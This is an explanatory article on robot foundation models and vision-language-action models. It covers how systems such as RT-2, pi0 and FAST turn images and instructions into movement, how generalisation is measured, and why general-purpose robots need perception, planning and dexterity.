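# Robot foundation models and general-purpose robots: what a robot needs in order to generalise across tasks

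## What is a robot foundation model, and what counts as a general-purpose robot?

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on data from many tasks, and usually from many robots, so that developers can use it as the starting point for many kinds of robot work. Most current examples take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, and produce movements. The term "foundation model" comes from the wider field of AI, where it also covers the language models behind systems such as ChatGPT. It refers to how developers make and use a model, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that it does not refer to a particular design. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that learn from very large, mixed collections of data and that developers can then adapt to many uses without starting from scratch.

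The hope behind these models is a general-purpose robot that can do any physical job people ask of it, within the limits of its body. Industrial robots have traditionally been mostly limited to a narrow range of tasks.

### From a programmed motion to a learned one

In the older approach to making a robot put a cup in a dishwasher, engineers write a mathematical model of the arm and design a controller that moves the gripper along a set path to pick up the cup from a marked spot on the counter and release it in the rack. Psiris and colleagues judge this approach efficient in structured and predictable surroundings, such as a production line. It adapts badly, though. If somebody leaves the cup a hand's width to the left, the gripper misses it, and an engineer has to change the program.

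A learned policy replaces the fixed path with software that chooses the robot's next movement from what the robot currently senses. The policy is trained on demonstrations, which are recordings of a task from start to finish. Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Each recording pairs what the robot sensed at a given moment (camera images and proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions) with the movement the person commanded. Training adjusts the policy's neural network until it gives a high probability to the movements people made.

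Let o be what the robot senses, ℓ the instruction, a the next short run of movements and π the policy. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the aim of training as maximising the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over all demonstrations. The formula does not include whether the cup reached the rack. The policy imitates what people did in similar situations, so its behaviour depends heavily on which situations they recorded.

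ACT, a method from 2023, learned fine two-handed skills on low-cost arms from fifty demonstrations per task, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works by Kadam and Parsa (2026). But each policy handles only one task on one robot, and the next task needs new recordings and new training. A foundation model is instead trained on recordings pooled from many tasks. Black and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies trained on data from many scenes and tasks could do more and coped better with scenes and tasks outside that data.

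### Vision-language models and vision-language-action models

Even pooled robot data is small compared with the data on the internet, so most robot foundation models start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that takes in images as well as text and answers in text. *VISOR* (2026), a paper on using VLMs to test robots, describes how they are usually built. An image encoder turns a picture into numbers, and a small connecting module passes these to a large language model, which processes them together with the words. VLMs are trained largely on internet images paired with captions. A VLM can identify the dishwasher in a photograph of a kitchen, but it has never controlled a robot and cannot make one open the dishwasher.

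A vision-language-action model (VLA) is usually a vision-language model (VLM) that also outputs robot movements. Developers train an existing VLM further on demonstrations, hoping that what it learned from the web (what a dishwasher looks like, what people mean by "clear the table") will carry over to physical control.

Training normally begins with pretraining, a long stage on broad data, followed by fine-tuning on a smaller, more specific set. The American start-up Physical Intelligence built its π0.5 model to do housework with mobile robots, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other robots, laboratory recordings, and images and text from the web. Recordings of the mobile robots in real homes came to only about 400 hours. A second phase then specialised the model for household work. Users can fine-tune again for their own purposes, and Kadam and Parsa note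 that several projects have adapted a model to a new task with about 50 demonstrations.

### Five ways in which a situation can be new

To generalise is to succeed in situations that the training data did not contain. Situations can be new in quite different ways, and much confusion about robot progress comes from treating them as one. Suppose a robot has learned to put cups in a dishwasher from demonstrations in a few kitchens. It might then face:

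- a new object, such as a tall glass mug unlike any cup in the recordings;
- a new room, where the dishwasher stands on the other side and the light is poor;
- a new wording, such as "could you clear away what I was drinking from?";
- a new robot body, or embodiment, with a different arm, hand or set of cameras;
- a new task, such as taking a clean cup out of the machine and hanging it on a hook.

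*X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot policies, uses a similar list. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies changes more finely, into 22 kinds, based on whether they affect the images the robot receives, the instruction, or the movements an expert would make. Repainting a cup changes only the images, while using a wider cup also changes the grip. Replacing "pick up the bottle" with "rotate the bottle" changes the instruction and the movement.

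In real-robot trials, Gao and colleagues found that open-source VLAs often struggled with changes in wording and meaning, despite pretraining on internet text. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that in earlier benchmarks, policies were usually more sensitive to changes in camera position or in the starting positions of the robot and objects than to changes in lighting and background.

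Still, a new task differs from the other kinds of change because it gives the robot a different goal. With an unfamiliar cup, kitchen, phrase or arm, the goal is to get a cup from the counter into the rack, as before, and the steps come in largely the same order. The robot has to recognise a familiar situation in unfamiliar images or words and adjust a familiar routine, perhaps by gripping wider or reaching lower. Hanging a clean cup on a hook, by contrast, requires a movement that no recording of loading contains. A policy that had learned only one routine, very robustly, could pass every test with odd cups in odd kitchens, so passing those tests is no evidence that it can do anything else.

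A famous early result shows how easily new knowledge can be mistaken for new physical skill. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter near photographs of three celebrities and told a robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. It had learned to link her name to her face from web training, which was an advance. But the robot data already contained many examples of people picking up an object and putting it down somewhere else, which was all the task physically required.

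Compositional generalisation means doing a new task by combining skills learned in other tasks. It falls between repeating a familiar routine and doing a wholly unfamiliar one. A robot that has learned to open cupboards, and separately to grasp cups, might put a cup away in a cupboard without ever having seen that done. Black and colleagues make a similar distinction for an unseen kitchen, where picking up a plate carries over readily if the data is varied enough, but other behaviours require the robot to adapt existing skills or use them in a new order. Gao and colleagues deliberately exclude the reordering of steps in long tasks from their taxonomy, so a good result across it would not show that a robot can generalise compositionally.

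Roboticists call a success zero-shot when the model had no training data for that task, or none for that task on that robot. It can be hard to establish that a task is new to a model, because a training set of thousands of hours may contain something close to it.

### Two ways of scoring a robot

Success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completed the whole task. Task progress is the average share of a task's steps that the robot completed, which gives credit for partial success. The two measures can differ greatly.

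In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) had two robot arms flip and serve a pancake. The task has five steps, and the evaluators recorded how often each of three policies completed each step. The last row shows each policy's progress, with every step weighted equally.

| Step completed | Policy A (18 runs) | Policy B (17 runs) | Policy C (23 runs) |
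|---|---|---|---|
| Right arm picks up its spatula | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Left arm picks up its spatula | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Robot flips the pancake | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| Robot picks up the pancake | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Pancake ends up on the plate | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Success rate | 83% | 65% | 17% |
| Task progress | 93% | 86% | 68% |

Policy C served the pancake in only 4 of 23 runs (17%), yet its task progress was 68%. The gap is useful to a researcher because it locates the problem in a single step, but the 17% success rate is the relevant number for someone who wants the robot to serve a pancake.

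Long tasks widen the gap even when no step is especially hard. If a robot completes each of five steps 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, it finishes the whole task in about 59% of attempts (0.9⁵), while its average progress is about 74% of the steps.

Progress scores also depend on how the evaluators divide up the task. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an online service that tests policies on real robots and gives points for each stage of a task. In its drawer-opening example, a robot gets two points out of ten for reaching the drawer and three for turning the gripper towards the handle, so it can earn half marks with the drawer still shut. On the service's first set of 30 tabletop tasks, the best model scored 61.84 out of 100 for progress and succeeded in 42.67% of attempts. That model had been fine-tuned on demonstrations that the organisers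 supplied, so the result mostly measures how well a model learns tasks it is shown, and gives little evidence of how it would do on tasks it was never shown.

A success rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the laboratory was reorganised, they tested it again with the shirt in the same starting positions, and it failed all eight times.

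### A short history

Until the early 2020s, robot learning mostly meant training a separate policy for each robot, task and environment. Psiris and colleagues date the entry of large language and vision models into robotics to between about 2018 and 2021. In that period the models had only supporting roles, such as identifying an object or turning a spoken request into a goal, while hand-engineered software still controlled the robot's movements.

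Google increased the scale of this work by building three test kitchens and buying 13 robots. Over 17 months, its workers teleoperated the robots to record more than 130,000 examples of everyday actions, such as picking things up and opening drawers. RT-1, announced in December 2022, was a single network of 35 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and it learned more than 700 tasks from these recordings. The team's comparisons suggested that variety in the data mattered more than volume. PaLM-E, a VLM that followed in March 2023, wrote commands in English for a smaller model to carry out. RT-2, from July 2023, had up to 55 billion parameters and wrote movements directly as text, so it didn't need the smaller model. It was the first model to be called a VLA.

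In October 2023, 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in the Open X-Embodiment collection. The following year, OpenVLA, a freely available model trained on part of that collection, outperformed a much larger variant of RT-2. Five roboticists left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence, which released its first model, π0, in October 2024 after training it on about 10,000 hours of robot data. By April 2025, robots running the company's π0.5 model were cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Its π0.7 model, from April 2026, reportedly enabled a type of robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that type.

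By late 2026 the field is crowded. 凤凰网's *教完聊天教干活* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Financial Times, puts Google DeepMind in the lead and describes Nvidia as concentrating on software for robot data collection, training and testing. In October, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced a system for unfamiliar homes and objects (Fox, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, 2026). Chinese companies spent years on machines that run and do backflips, and are now investing in the AI that would make those machines useful (Reuters, *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves*, 2026). DeepSeek and Moonshot, known for language models, are hiring robotics researchers, and DeepSeek holds a stake in the robot maker Unitree.

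OpenAI, by contrast, disbanded its separate robotics team in November 2026 and moved the researchers to other groups because its general models had turned out to be directly usable on robots (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). Google also now has general Gemini models that control robot arms by writing code, rather than outputting movements as a VLA does. It is therefore an open question whether robots will continue to need specialised models.

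### A working definition

People in the field use "general-purpose" and "generalist" loosely. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) uses "generalist robot" for a system that takes a task instruction and input from several senses and changes something in the world. That describes the robot's inputs and outputs, so a machine that could only load cups on request would seem to qualify. AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese robot-AI company predicted in September that humanoids would complete most "general-purpose tasks" from spoken instructions as soon as 2027, but would take much longer to become useful around the house. He evidently used the term to refer to the range of tasks a robot can do, rather than how dependably it does them.

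Under a definition that experiments can test, a general-purpose robot takes instructions in ordinary language and completes a wide range of physical tasks, including tasks for which its model had no demonstrations. It does this among objects and in places that are new to it, reliably enough that nobody has to stand by.

Success rate is the measure for that last condition, since a person still has to finish the job if a dishwasher is only half loaded. The required rate depends on how serious a failure is, so it will be higher for wine glasses than for plastic cups. A robot with one body can be general-purpose, because the definition does not require its model to work on other bodies. A model that could do so would still be valuable, because it would spare every manufacturer from starting from scratch. The definition also allows more than one network, such as one model that plans and another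 that moves the arms.

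## Why would a robot need both precise perception and complex planning?

The argument that a general-purpose robot needs both abilities has three premises:

1. Useful physical tasks usually take many steps.
2. Most of those steps require accurate contact with objects.
3. The right steps, and their order, depend on a situation that nobody scripted in advance.

A robot cannot touch things accurately without knowing where they are, so it needs precise perception. It has no script to follow, so it also needs planning, which here means choosing each step with the later steps in mind. (The robot doesn't have to write its plan down.)

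Housework is a good example of work that needs both precise perception and complex planning. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest for robot policies in simulation, has 100 household tasks, from switching on a radio to cooking a meal. Its demonstrations average nearly six minutes each, based on totals in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026). In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) observe that a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. They also point out how much a familiar job can vary, since a dishwasher may be nearly full or nearly empty and the food on the plates fresh or dried.

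Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) make a similar argument in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*. They argue that a robot with strong control but weak reasoning cannot interpret abstract goals, and that one with strong reasoning but weak control cannot act in the world.

### A closed fridge and two full hands

Suppose somebody asks a two-armed robot to put a glass dish of leftovers and a jug of milk in the fridge.

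With good perception but poor planning, the robot locates both objects to the millimetre, picks up one in each hand, and carries them to a closed fridge that it has no free hand to open. Larchenko and colleagues give this as an example of their policy doing steps in the wrong order in simulation. A robot that opened the door first could still get stuck if the shelf was full and it had not made room before fetching the dish.

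With good planning but poor perception, the robot opens the door, moves some jars aside and goes back for the dish. Its estimate of the dish's position is two centimetres off, so the gripper closes on air or pushes the dish off the counter. Larchenko and colleagues had this problem when they let GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model from OpenAI, direct the simulated robot on some tasks. The model missed grasps by centimetres when it estimated positions from camera pixels. The team then supplied positions computed from depth images, which were almost perfectly accurate in the simulator. They count this among the three changes to the model's tools that mattered most.

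Researchers can also keep the movement policy fixed and change only the planning. Galanti and colleagues tested a real robot arm on 30 tabletop tasks, five times each. Given the whole instruction, the π0.5 policy succeeded in 95% of attempts at simple tasks, such as putting an aubergine on a plate, but in none at multi-step tasks, such as "put exactly 2 objects in the cup". They then added a vision-language model that broke the instruction into short commands and checked each result. This raised success on the multi-step tasks to 100% without further training of the policy.

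Some of that gain came from a separate program that the combined system could use to calculate grasps from the geometry of the scene. On its own, that program completed 25% of the multi-step attempts, and 49% of attempts across all 30 tasks, compared with 17% for π0.5 alone. The combined system reached 97%, so most of the remaining improvement probably came from planning and checking.

*WatchAct* (2026) tested the reverse by giving π0.5 a perfect plan. The robot still did badly on long tasks because it had to get every step right, and the arm often finished one step in a position from which it could not start the next. It also picked up the wrong objects or put things in the wrong place.

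If the argument is sound, a robot needs both abilities for this kind of work, but having both may not be enough. A robot that rarely makes a mistake in perception or planning can still fail most of its tasks when they are long, because each step is another chance for a mistake.

### The arithmetic of twenty steps

Suppose putting dinner away takes twenty steps, and the robot completes each one with probability p, regardless of how the others went. The chance of completing all twenty is p²⁰, which is about 36% if p is 95% and about 82% if p is 99%.

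If the robot notices every failure and retries the failed step once, its chance of completing a step becomes 1 − (1 − p)². For p = 95%, this is 99.75%, and the chance of completing the whole task rises to about 95%. A robot that fails one attempt in 20 is then as reliable as one that fails one in 400 and never retries. The gain shrinks quickly if the robot misses some failures, or if a second attempt is less likely to work than the first.

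| Chance of completing all twenty steps | 95% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 36% | 82% |
| Robot notices every failure and retries once | 95% | 99.8% |
| Robot notices half of its failures and retries once | 59% | 90% |
| Robot notices every failure, but only half of the retries work | 60% | 90% |

These figures hold only if the robot has the right list of steps. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) describes a real robot that was told to put every object on a table into the bin. Its plan listed one snack bag twice and left out a box. Even if the robot had completed every step in the plan, with or without retries, the box would still have been on the table.

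They also assume that the steps are independent, which they seldom are. If the robot puts a jug down too near the edge of a shelf, the next step becomes harder. But if the failures are concentrated in a few awkward kitchens, the robot will complete more whole tasks than the formula predicts. For this reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers language-model agents in general, treats the formula only as a baseline.

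Retries depend on each other too. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly rewrote a program for stacking cubes. Adding a retry after missed grasps did not improve success, because the arm approached the cube from the same angle and depth as before. Varying the approach helped after the agent corrected a placement error that the variation introduced. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) proves a general limit for robots whose failures never change their choice of method. If the first choice is right with probability ρ on each of N independent subtasks, the chance of completing all of them cannot exceed ρᴺ, however many times the robot retries. With ρ at 70% and five subtasks, the limit is 17%.

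Finally, the failure has to be reversible. A robot can try again after missing a glass, but not after dropping it. Rivière and Denain make the same point about cooking, where timing often makes an error irreversible.

Measured gains from retrying are smaller than those from an ideal retry. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tested a method that detects signs of failure, moves the arm back to an earlier position and lets the unchanged policy continue from there. This cut failure rates by 19–48% on long simulated tasks. The perfect retry in the table removes more than 90% of failures when each step has a 95% chance of success.

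### Noticing that a step has failed

A programmer's tests report failure automatically, but a robot that has closed its gripper gets no such report of whether it is holding the cup. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, therefore built a system in which a vision-language model examines the camera images after each manipulation and judges whether it had the expected result.

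They tested this checker on 90 moments from real runs, split equally among completed, unfinished and failed actions. It was right 93.3% of the time. Its only errors were accepting 6.7% of the failures and 13.3% of the unfinished actions as complete. The sample is small. In the twenty-step example, missing 6.7% of failures would lower the chance of success from 95% to about 89%. In a similar calculation for five steps with an 80% success rate each, Wang and colleagues find that allowing up to five attempts per step raises the chance of success from 33% to 91%. Their formula assumes that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt.

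If a checker wrongly reports that a step failed, the robot wastes one retry, but if it wrongly reports success, the robot goes on to the next step although the conditions for it don't hold, as *From Dialogue to Execution* (2026) notes. There is no limit to the harm that can follow, so it is safer for a checker to report failure when it is unsure. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) examined 231 failed attempts in simulation and found that in 79% of them the agent stopped with simulation time left because it gave up, ran out of planning turns or wrongly declared success.

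The robot therefore needs perception to check whether each step of its plan worked, as well as to guide its hand. It needs sight or touch to tell whether it is holding a cup or has missed it. It also needs the plan to specify what should be true after each step, and it needs a way to respond when that isn't true. In the system of Wang and colleagues, the checker reports the cause of a failure along with its verdict. If the cause is that the robot stopped too far from the bottle, for example, the planner can then move the robot closer. They compared their system with alternatives including a planner based on SayCan, an earlier method in which a language model picks the robot's next skill. That planner received no verdict on the previous skill. Their system's lead over the alternatives widened as the tasks became more complex.

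### Useful robots with neither ability

Many robots do valuable work without precise perception or complex planning. An arm in a car factory welds the same joint thousands of times. The market for robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers is worth about $10 billion, according to Rivière and Denain, despite the machines' narrow abilities.

Some robots don't need both precise perception and complex planning, because their work lacks at least one of the conditions that make both necessary. A factory arm doesn't have to find the car frame, which is held in a fixed place, and engineers have already written the arm's sequence of movements. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't have to grasp anything and can cover the floor in almost any order. Other robots need one ability and very little of the other. Amazon's Vulcan arm has to adjust its grip to warehouse items ranging from books to bags of sweets, but it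 needs little planning because each pick is a short job, and it calls for a person when it cannot manage.

The objection narrows the conclusion to general-purpose robots, and much of the money in robotics may be in other kinds of robots. Rivière and Denain report a view that manufacturers have already divided their work between specialised machines and people, leaving few jobs for a more dexterous robot to take over. They also give the counterargument that general-purpose robots could bring automation to firms too small for a custom assembly line. The case for generality is clearer in homes, where people are unlikely to want to retrain a robot after buying new pans.

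### Skilled movement as a third requirement

Besides perception and planning, a robot needs dexterity. A person can watch a cook crack an egg with one hand, understand every movement, and still make a mess of it. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's first Gemini models for robots, lists dexterity as one of three qualities that such models need, along with generality and interactivity.

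Larchenko and colleagues labelled the causes of failure on ten simulated tasks, first for their 2025 contest entry and again for the learned policy they trained in 2026. The share of attempts that succeeded completely rose from 20% to 36%. Failures due to doing things in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7 (the counts are fractional because an attempt with several causes is split among them), while failures of dexterity stayed at about 30. They suggest this is partly because a robot that no longer gets stuck early reaches more of the difficult grasps. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) sorted 301 failures into errors of planning, memory and execution, and likewise found that execution caused the most trouble, especially the handling of objects.

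Such counts cannot fully separate movement errors from perception errors, because a robot may miss a cup when it moves its hand inaccurately or when it misjudges where the cup is. *Stage by Stage* (2026) found both kinds of problem. The tasks with the lowest success rates involved either delicate contact, such as stirring vegetables or handling a straw, or similar objects that the robot could confuse, such as a white mug and a yellow-and-white one.

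GPT-6 Astra had nearly exact positions and could plan, and it did far better than Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy on the 14 tasks they assigned to it. But it still struggled with pouring and other dynamic movements, and it sometimes put things down imprecisely. Its perception was incomplete, because it received no information about force or contact. The team thinks more practice would remove most of these failures, which is a reason to treat skill as separate from perception and planning.

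Speed is part of the same requirement. Rivière and Denain say robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they do not consider this the main obstacle to using them, because a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. Slowness within a single movement is a worse problem. GPT-6 Astra took about 17 times longer than real time, in a simulator that paused whenever the model was thinking. If a real robot stopped to think while pouring milk, the milk would keep flowing. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says Google DeepMind is still working on both precision and speed to match human dexterity.

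This objection is right because accurate contact depends on skilled movement as much as on perception. A robot therefore needs skilled movement as well as precise perception and complex planning. Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless are often the hardest to build into machines, gives some reason to expect that skilled movement will take the longest to develop.

### Is the division artificial?

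In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) rejected dividing a robot into parts that perceive, plan and act. He built his mobile robots from many simple activities running in parallel, each linked directly to the world through its own sensing and movement. The robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. A robot of this type that collects drinks cans has no map of the room and no plan, and its hand might start to move as soon as its sensors register a streak of red and the surroundings stop shifting.

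Replying in the same journal, the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) accepted in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* that reactive control can achieve a surprising amount, and tried to identify its limits. It works if the robot can see enough from where it stands to choose an action, and if that action won't cause irreversible trouble later. A jigsaw puzzle meets both conditions, because a piece that fits now will never have to come out again. Rearranging a fridge to fit a new pot does not, because moving one thing can block another. Making tea for guests doesn't either, because somebody has to work out how many cups and how much water are needed, and load the tray so that it stays stable on the way to the parlour. Kirsh thought reactive control could take over the pouring and stirring once everything was laid out.

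Kirsh's test implies that an unfamiliar situation calls for planning only when what the robot can sense now doesn't determine what it should do now. Brooks's objection still applies to the assumption that planning must be a separate component working from a complete model of the room, but the robot has to open the fridge before filling both hands whether or not its planning works that way.

A modern version of the objection is that one trained network might learn to perceive, plan and move together. Psiris and colleagues describe a shift in robotics from separate modules towards integrated systems, and the contest results give this view some support. Larchenko and colleagues halved their order errors without adding a separate planner. They trace many of the earlier errors to demonstrations in which the operator kept moving after finishing the task. They removed those endings before training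 the new policy, but did not measure the effect of that change alone. The policy also adapted to its own mistakes. Once, after putting a bin down too early, it dropped a can straight into the bin and skipped the usual step of picking the bin up.

Other systems use two models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* pairs a VLA with an embodied reasoning model that makes detailed plans, and the two work as one system. The argument for combining perception and planning allows for either one model or two, as does the definition of a general-purpose robot. A single network would be enough if it reliably opened the door first.

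In either design, the abilities have to work together. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) finds long plans unreliable when developers treat planning separately from motor skill, partly because a planner may then set goals that the policy cannot reach. A single network can have a similar problem. Larchenko and colleagues' policy also predicts which stage of the task the robot has reached. In a book-packing task, the team confirmed that this prediction was correct, yet the robot sometimes reached for the books before putting the box in place.

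## How does one model turn images and instructions into movement?

Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a number from a fixed vocabulary. Google's RT-2, the first VLA, produced robot commands the same way, as tokens. Many newer VLAs are still built around a VLM but produce movements with a second, smaller network, because a robot arm needs many precise commands every second.

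### RT-2: movements as text

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) built RT-2 by training existing VLMs on robot recordings formatted as questions and answers. Each question includes a camera image and asks what action the robot should take to do a task, such as picking up a can. The answer is a string of eight whole numbers that describes one small movement. After the robot moves, the model receives the same question with a new image.

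The example below is from a run in which the robot picked up a chocolate bar.

| Place in the string | What the number sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to end the task | 1 |
| 2–4 | Change in the gripper's position along three axes | 128, 124, 136 |
| 5–7 | Change in the gripper's rotation about three axes | 121, 158, 111 |
| 8 | How far the gripper extends | 255 |

In a press account, Lee describes the position numbers as coordinates for the gripper to move to, but Brohan and colleagues define them as displacements from its current position.

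The team divided the range of each quantity, except the signal to end the task, into 256 equal bins. If the range along one axis runs from 10 cm backwards to 10 cm forwards, each bin is 200 mm ÷ 256, or about 0.8 mm, wide. If the bins are numbered from 0 to 255, bin 128 is just past the middle and means almost no movement. With the same range on every axis, bin 124 means about 3 mm in one direction and bin 136 about 7 mm in the other. Rounding to the middle of a bin adds an error of at most 0.4 mm, which hardly matters when picking up a can.

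The numbers also had to match tokens in the VLM's vocabulary. One of the two VLMs the team used already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. The other did not, so the team overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. During robot control, the software allowed only valid movement tokens, so the model could not reply with a sentence. The team added no new parts to the network and used the same parameters to answer questions and move the arm.

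RT-2 was no better than its predecessor, RT-1, on familiar tasks, where both succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, both versions of RT-2 averaged 62%, compared with 32% for RT-1, which had learned from the same robot recordings. The gap was wider for instructions that required knowledge missing from those recordings, such as symbols, sums and faces. On these, the larger version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of attempts and RT-1 in 17%. On instructions involving celebrities, such as moving the can to Taylor Swift, the larger version succeeded in 53% of attempts.

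Most of this advantage came from starting with a VLM. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 9% in unfamiliar conditions when the team trained it from scratch, and 42% when they started from a VLM and trained it on robot data alone. Mixing the original web data into the robot training raised this to 44%. At 55 billion parameters, the web data made a bigger difference, raising the average from 52% to 63%. Brohan and colleagues think the web data kept the model from forgetting what it had learned as a VLM.

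RT-2 did not learn any new motions from the web data. It did badly at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding a towel. In a separate tabletop test, it found the right pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table.

### Why newer models predict movements in chunks

RT-2 was also slow. The 55-billion-parameter version ran in a Google data centre and produced one to three movements a second, while the 5-billion version produced about five, or 40 numbers a second. Physical Intelligence's two-armed robots take 50 commands a second. Each command has 14 numbers, for six joints and a gripper on each arm, so the robots need 700 numbers a second.

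Newer models therefore predict an action chunk, a short run of future movements, all at once, so they process the camera images only once per chunk. According to *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025), chunks also reduce the build-up of small errors and make movement more consistent over time. A policy that predicted each movement separately might start to reach round the left of a jug and then switch to the right.

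OpenVLA, the freely available model from 2024, has 7 billion parameters and outputs single movements as tokens, much as RT-2 does. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA on their own recordings and compared it with π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters and predicts chunks of 50 movements. π0 scored higher on all five tasks, including folding shirts and bagging groceries, even when it had no more training steps than OpenVLA. Each task had only ten attempts, but the differences were large. The researchers attribute OpenVLA's difficulty to its lack of chunks, but π0 also generates movements by a different method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chunking.

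### How noise becomes a trajectory

A chunk of 50 movements, each made up of 14 numbers, would still be slow to produce if the model generated its 700 tokens one after another. π0 instead produces all 50 movements together, using an extra network called the action expert. This network has about 300 million parameters, a tenth as many as the VLM it works with.

The action expert learns by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind many image generators. During training, the software takes a real chunk from a demonstration, mixes it with random noise, and trains the network to output the direction that leads from the noise to the real chunk. In symbols, the mixture is

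x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

and training minimises the average of

‖v(x, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

where:

- A is the demonstrated chunk, as a list of numbers;
- ε is a list of random numbers of the same length;
- τ is a number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the real chunk), which the software picks at random for each example;
- o is everything the model receives, which here means the images, the instruction and proprioception;
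- v is the network's output, the direction in which it would change x.

(Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their own procedure for generating movements requires A − ε.)

If the person's movement was 0.8 for one number in the chunk and the noise is −0.4, the mixture halfway between them, at τ = 0.5, is 0.2. The network receives 0.2 along with the images and instruction, and the correct output is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2.

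When the robot is working there is no demonstration to aim for. The action expert starts from pure noise, 50 random movements that would make the arm jitter if it carried them out. The network outputs a direction for every number in the chunk, and the software moves each number a tenth of the way. It does this ten times:

x ← x + 0.1 × v(x, o, τ)

In the example, a perfect network would start at −0.4 and add 0.12 ten times to reach 0.8. Across the whole chunk, the random values gradually become one smooth trajectory that suits the scene.

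Flow matching avoids a problem with training a network to output the demonstrated movement directly. If half of the people in the recordings reached round the left of a jug and half round the right, a network that minimised its average error would output a path through the middle, and the robot would hit the jug. With flow matching, the noise that the chunk starts from soon tips it towards one side, and the later steps continue that way. Different noise can lead to a different route, but each route resembles one that somebody took.

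The action expert is quick because it is small and the VLM runs only once per chunk. The VLM's parameters process images and words, and the action expert's parameters process joint positions and noisy movements. The movement tokens can draw on the VLM's processing of the scene through attention, the operation by which a transformer network combines information from different tokens. The VLM cannot draw on the movement tokens, so its results stay the same through all ten steps and the software can store them. Black and colleagues found that a consumer graphics card took 46 milliseconds to process three images and the instruction, and 27 milliseconds to run all ten steps of the action expert.

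### FAST: compressing movements into fewer tokens

Flow matching gives fast, precise control, but π0 was slow to train. Models that predict actions as tokens learn faster if the tokens represent the actions well. Pertsch and colleagues found that RT-2's tokens, which divide movements into bins, work badly when a robot must act many times a second.

They showed why with a toy problem in which a small network had to draw a smooth curve through four points. Using 256 bins, the network did well when the curve had few samples. As they raised the number of samples towards 800, the curve became no more complicated, but the network's errors grew steeply until it just repeated the first value. Neighbouring samples were now almost identical, so the network could predict most tokens by copying the previous one, and it learned little from doing so.

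Their remedy, FAST, compresses each chunk before training:

1. It scales each quantity so that nearly all its values lie between −1 and 1.
2. It describes each quantity's path through the chunk as a sum of cosine waves, as JPEG compression does for pictures. Slow waves give the overall shape and fast ones the sudden changes.
3. It multiplies the size of each wave by a fixed factor and rounds it to a whole number. Most of the fast waves become zero, because robot movements are mostly smooth.
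4. It lists the slow waves first and merges combinations that occur often into single tokens, a method that language models also use for text.

To move the robot, the software reverses these steps. A version of π0 that predicts FAST tokens matched the original's performance with up to five times less training, but it still produces its tokens one at a time. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version takes about 750 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk, roughly ten times as long as the original π0. It also took twice as long to clear a table as the model introduced in that paper. *FASTer* (2025) is designed to close this gap by using learned compression and predicting tokens in blocks.

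### What a VLM can lose when it learns to move

Training on robot data changes the parameters that hold a VLM's general knowledge. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting loss by testing VLAs on twelve standard sets of questions about images. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the twelve, while the VLM it was built from scored above zero on all of them, including 42.5 on questions about text in photographs.

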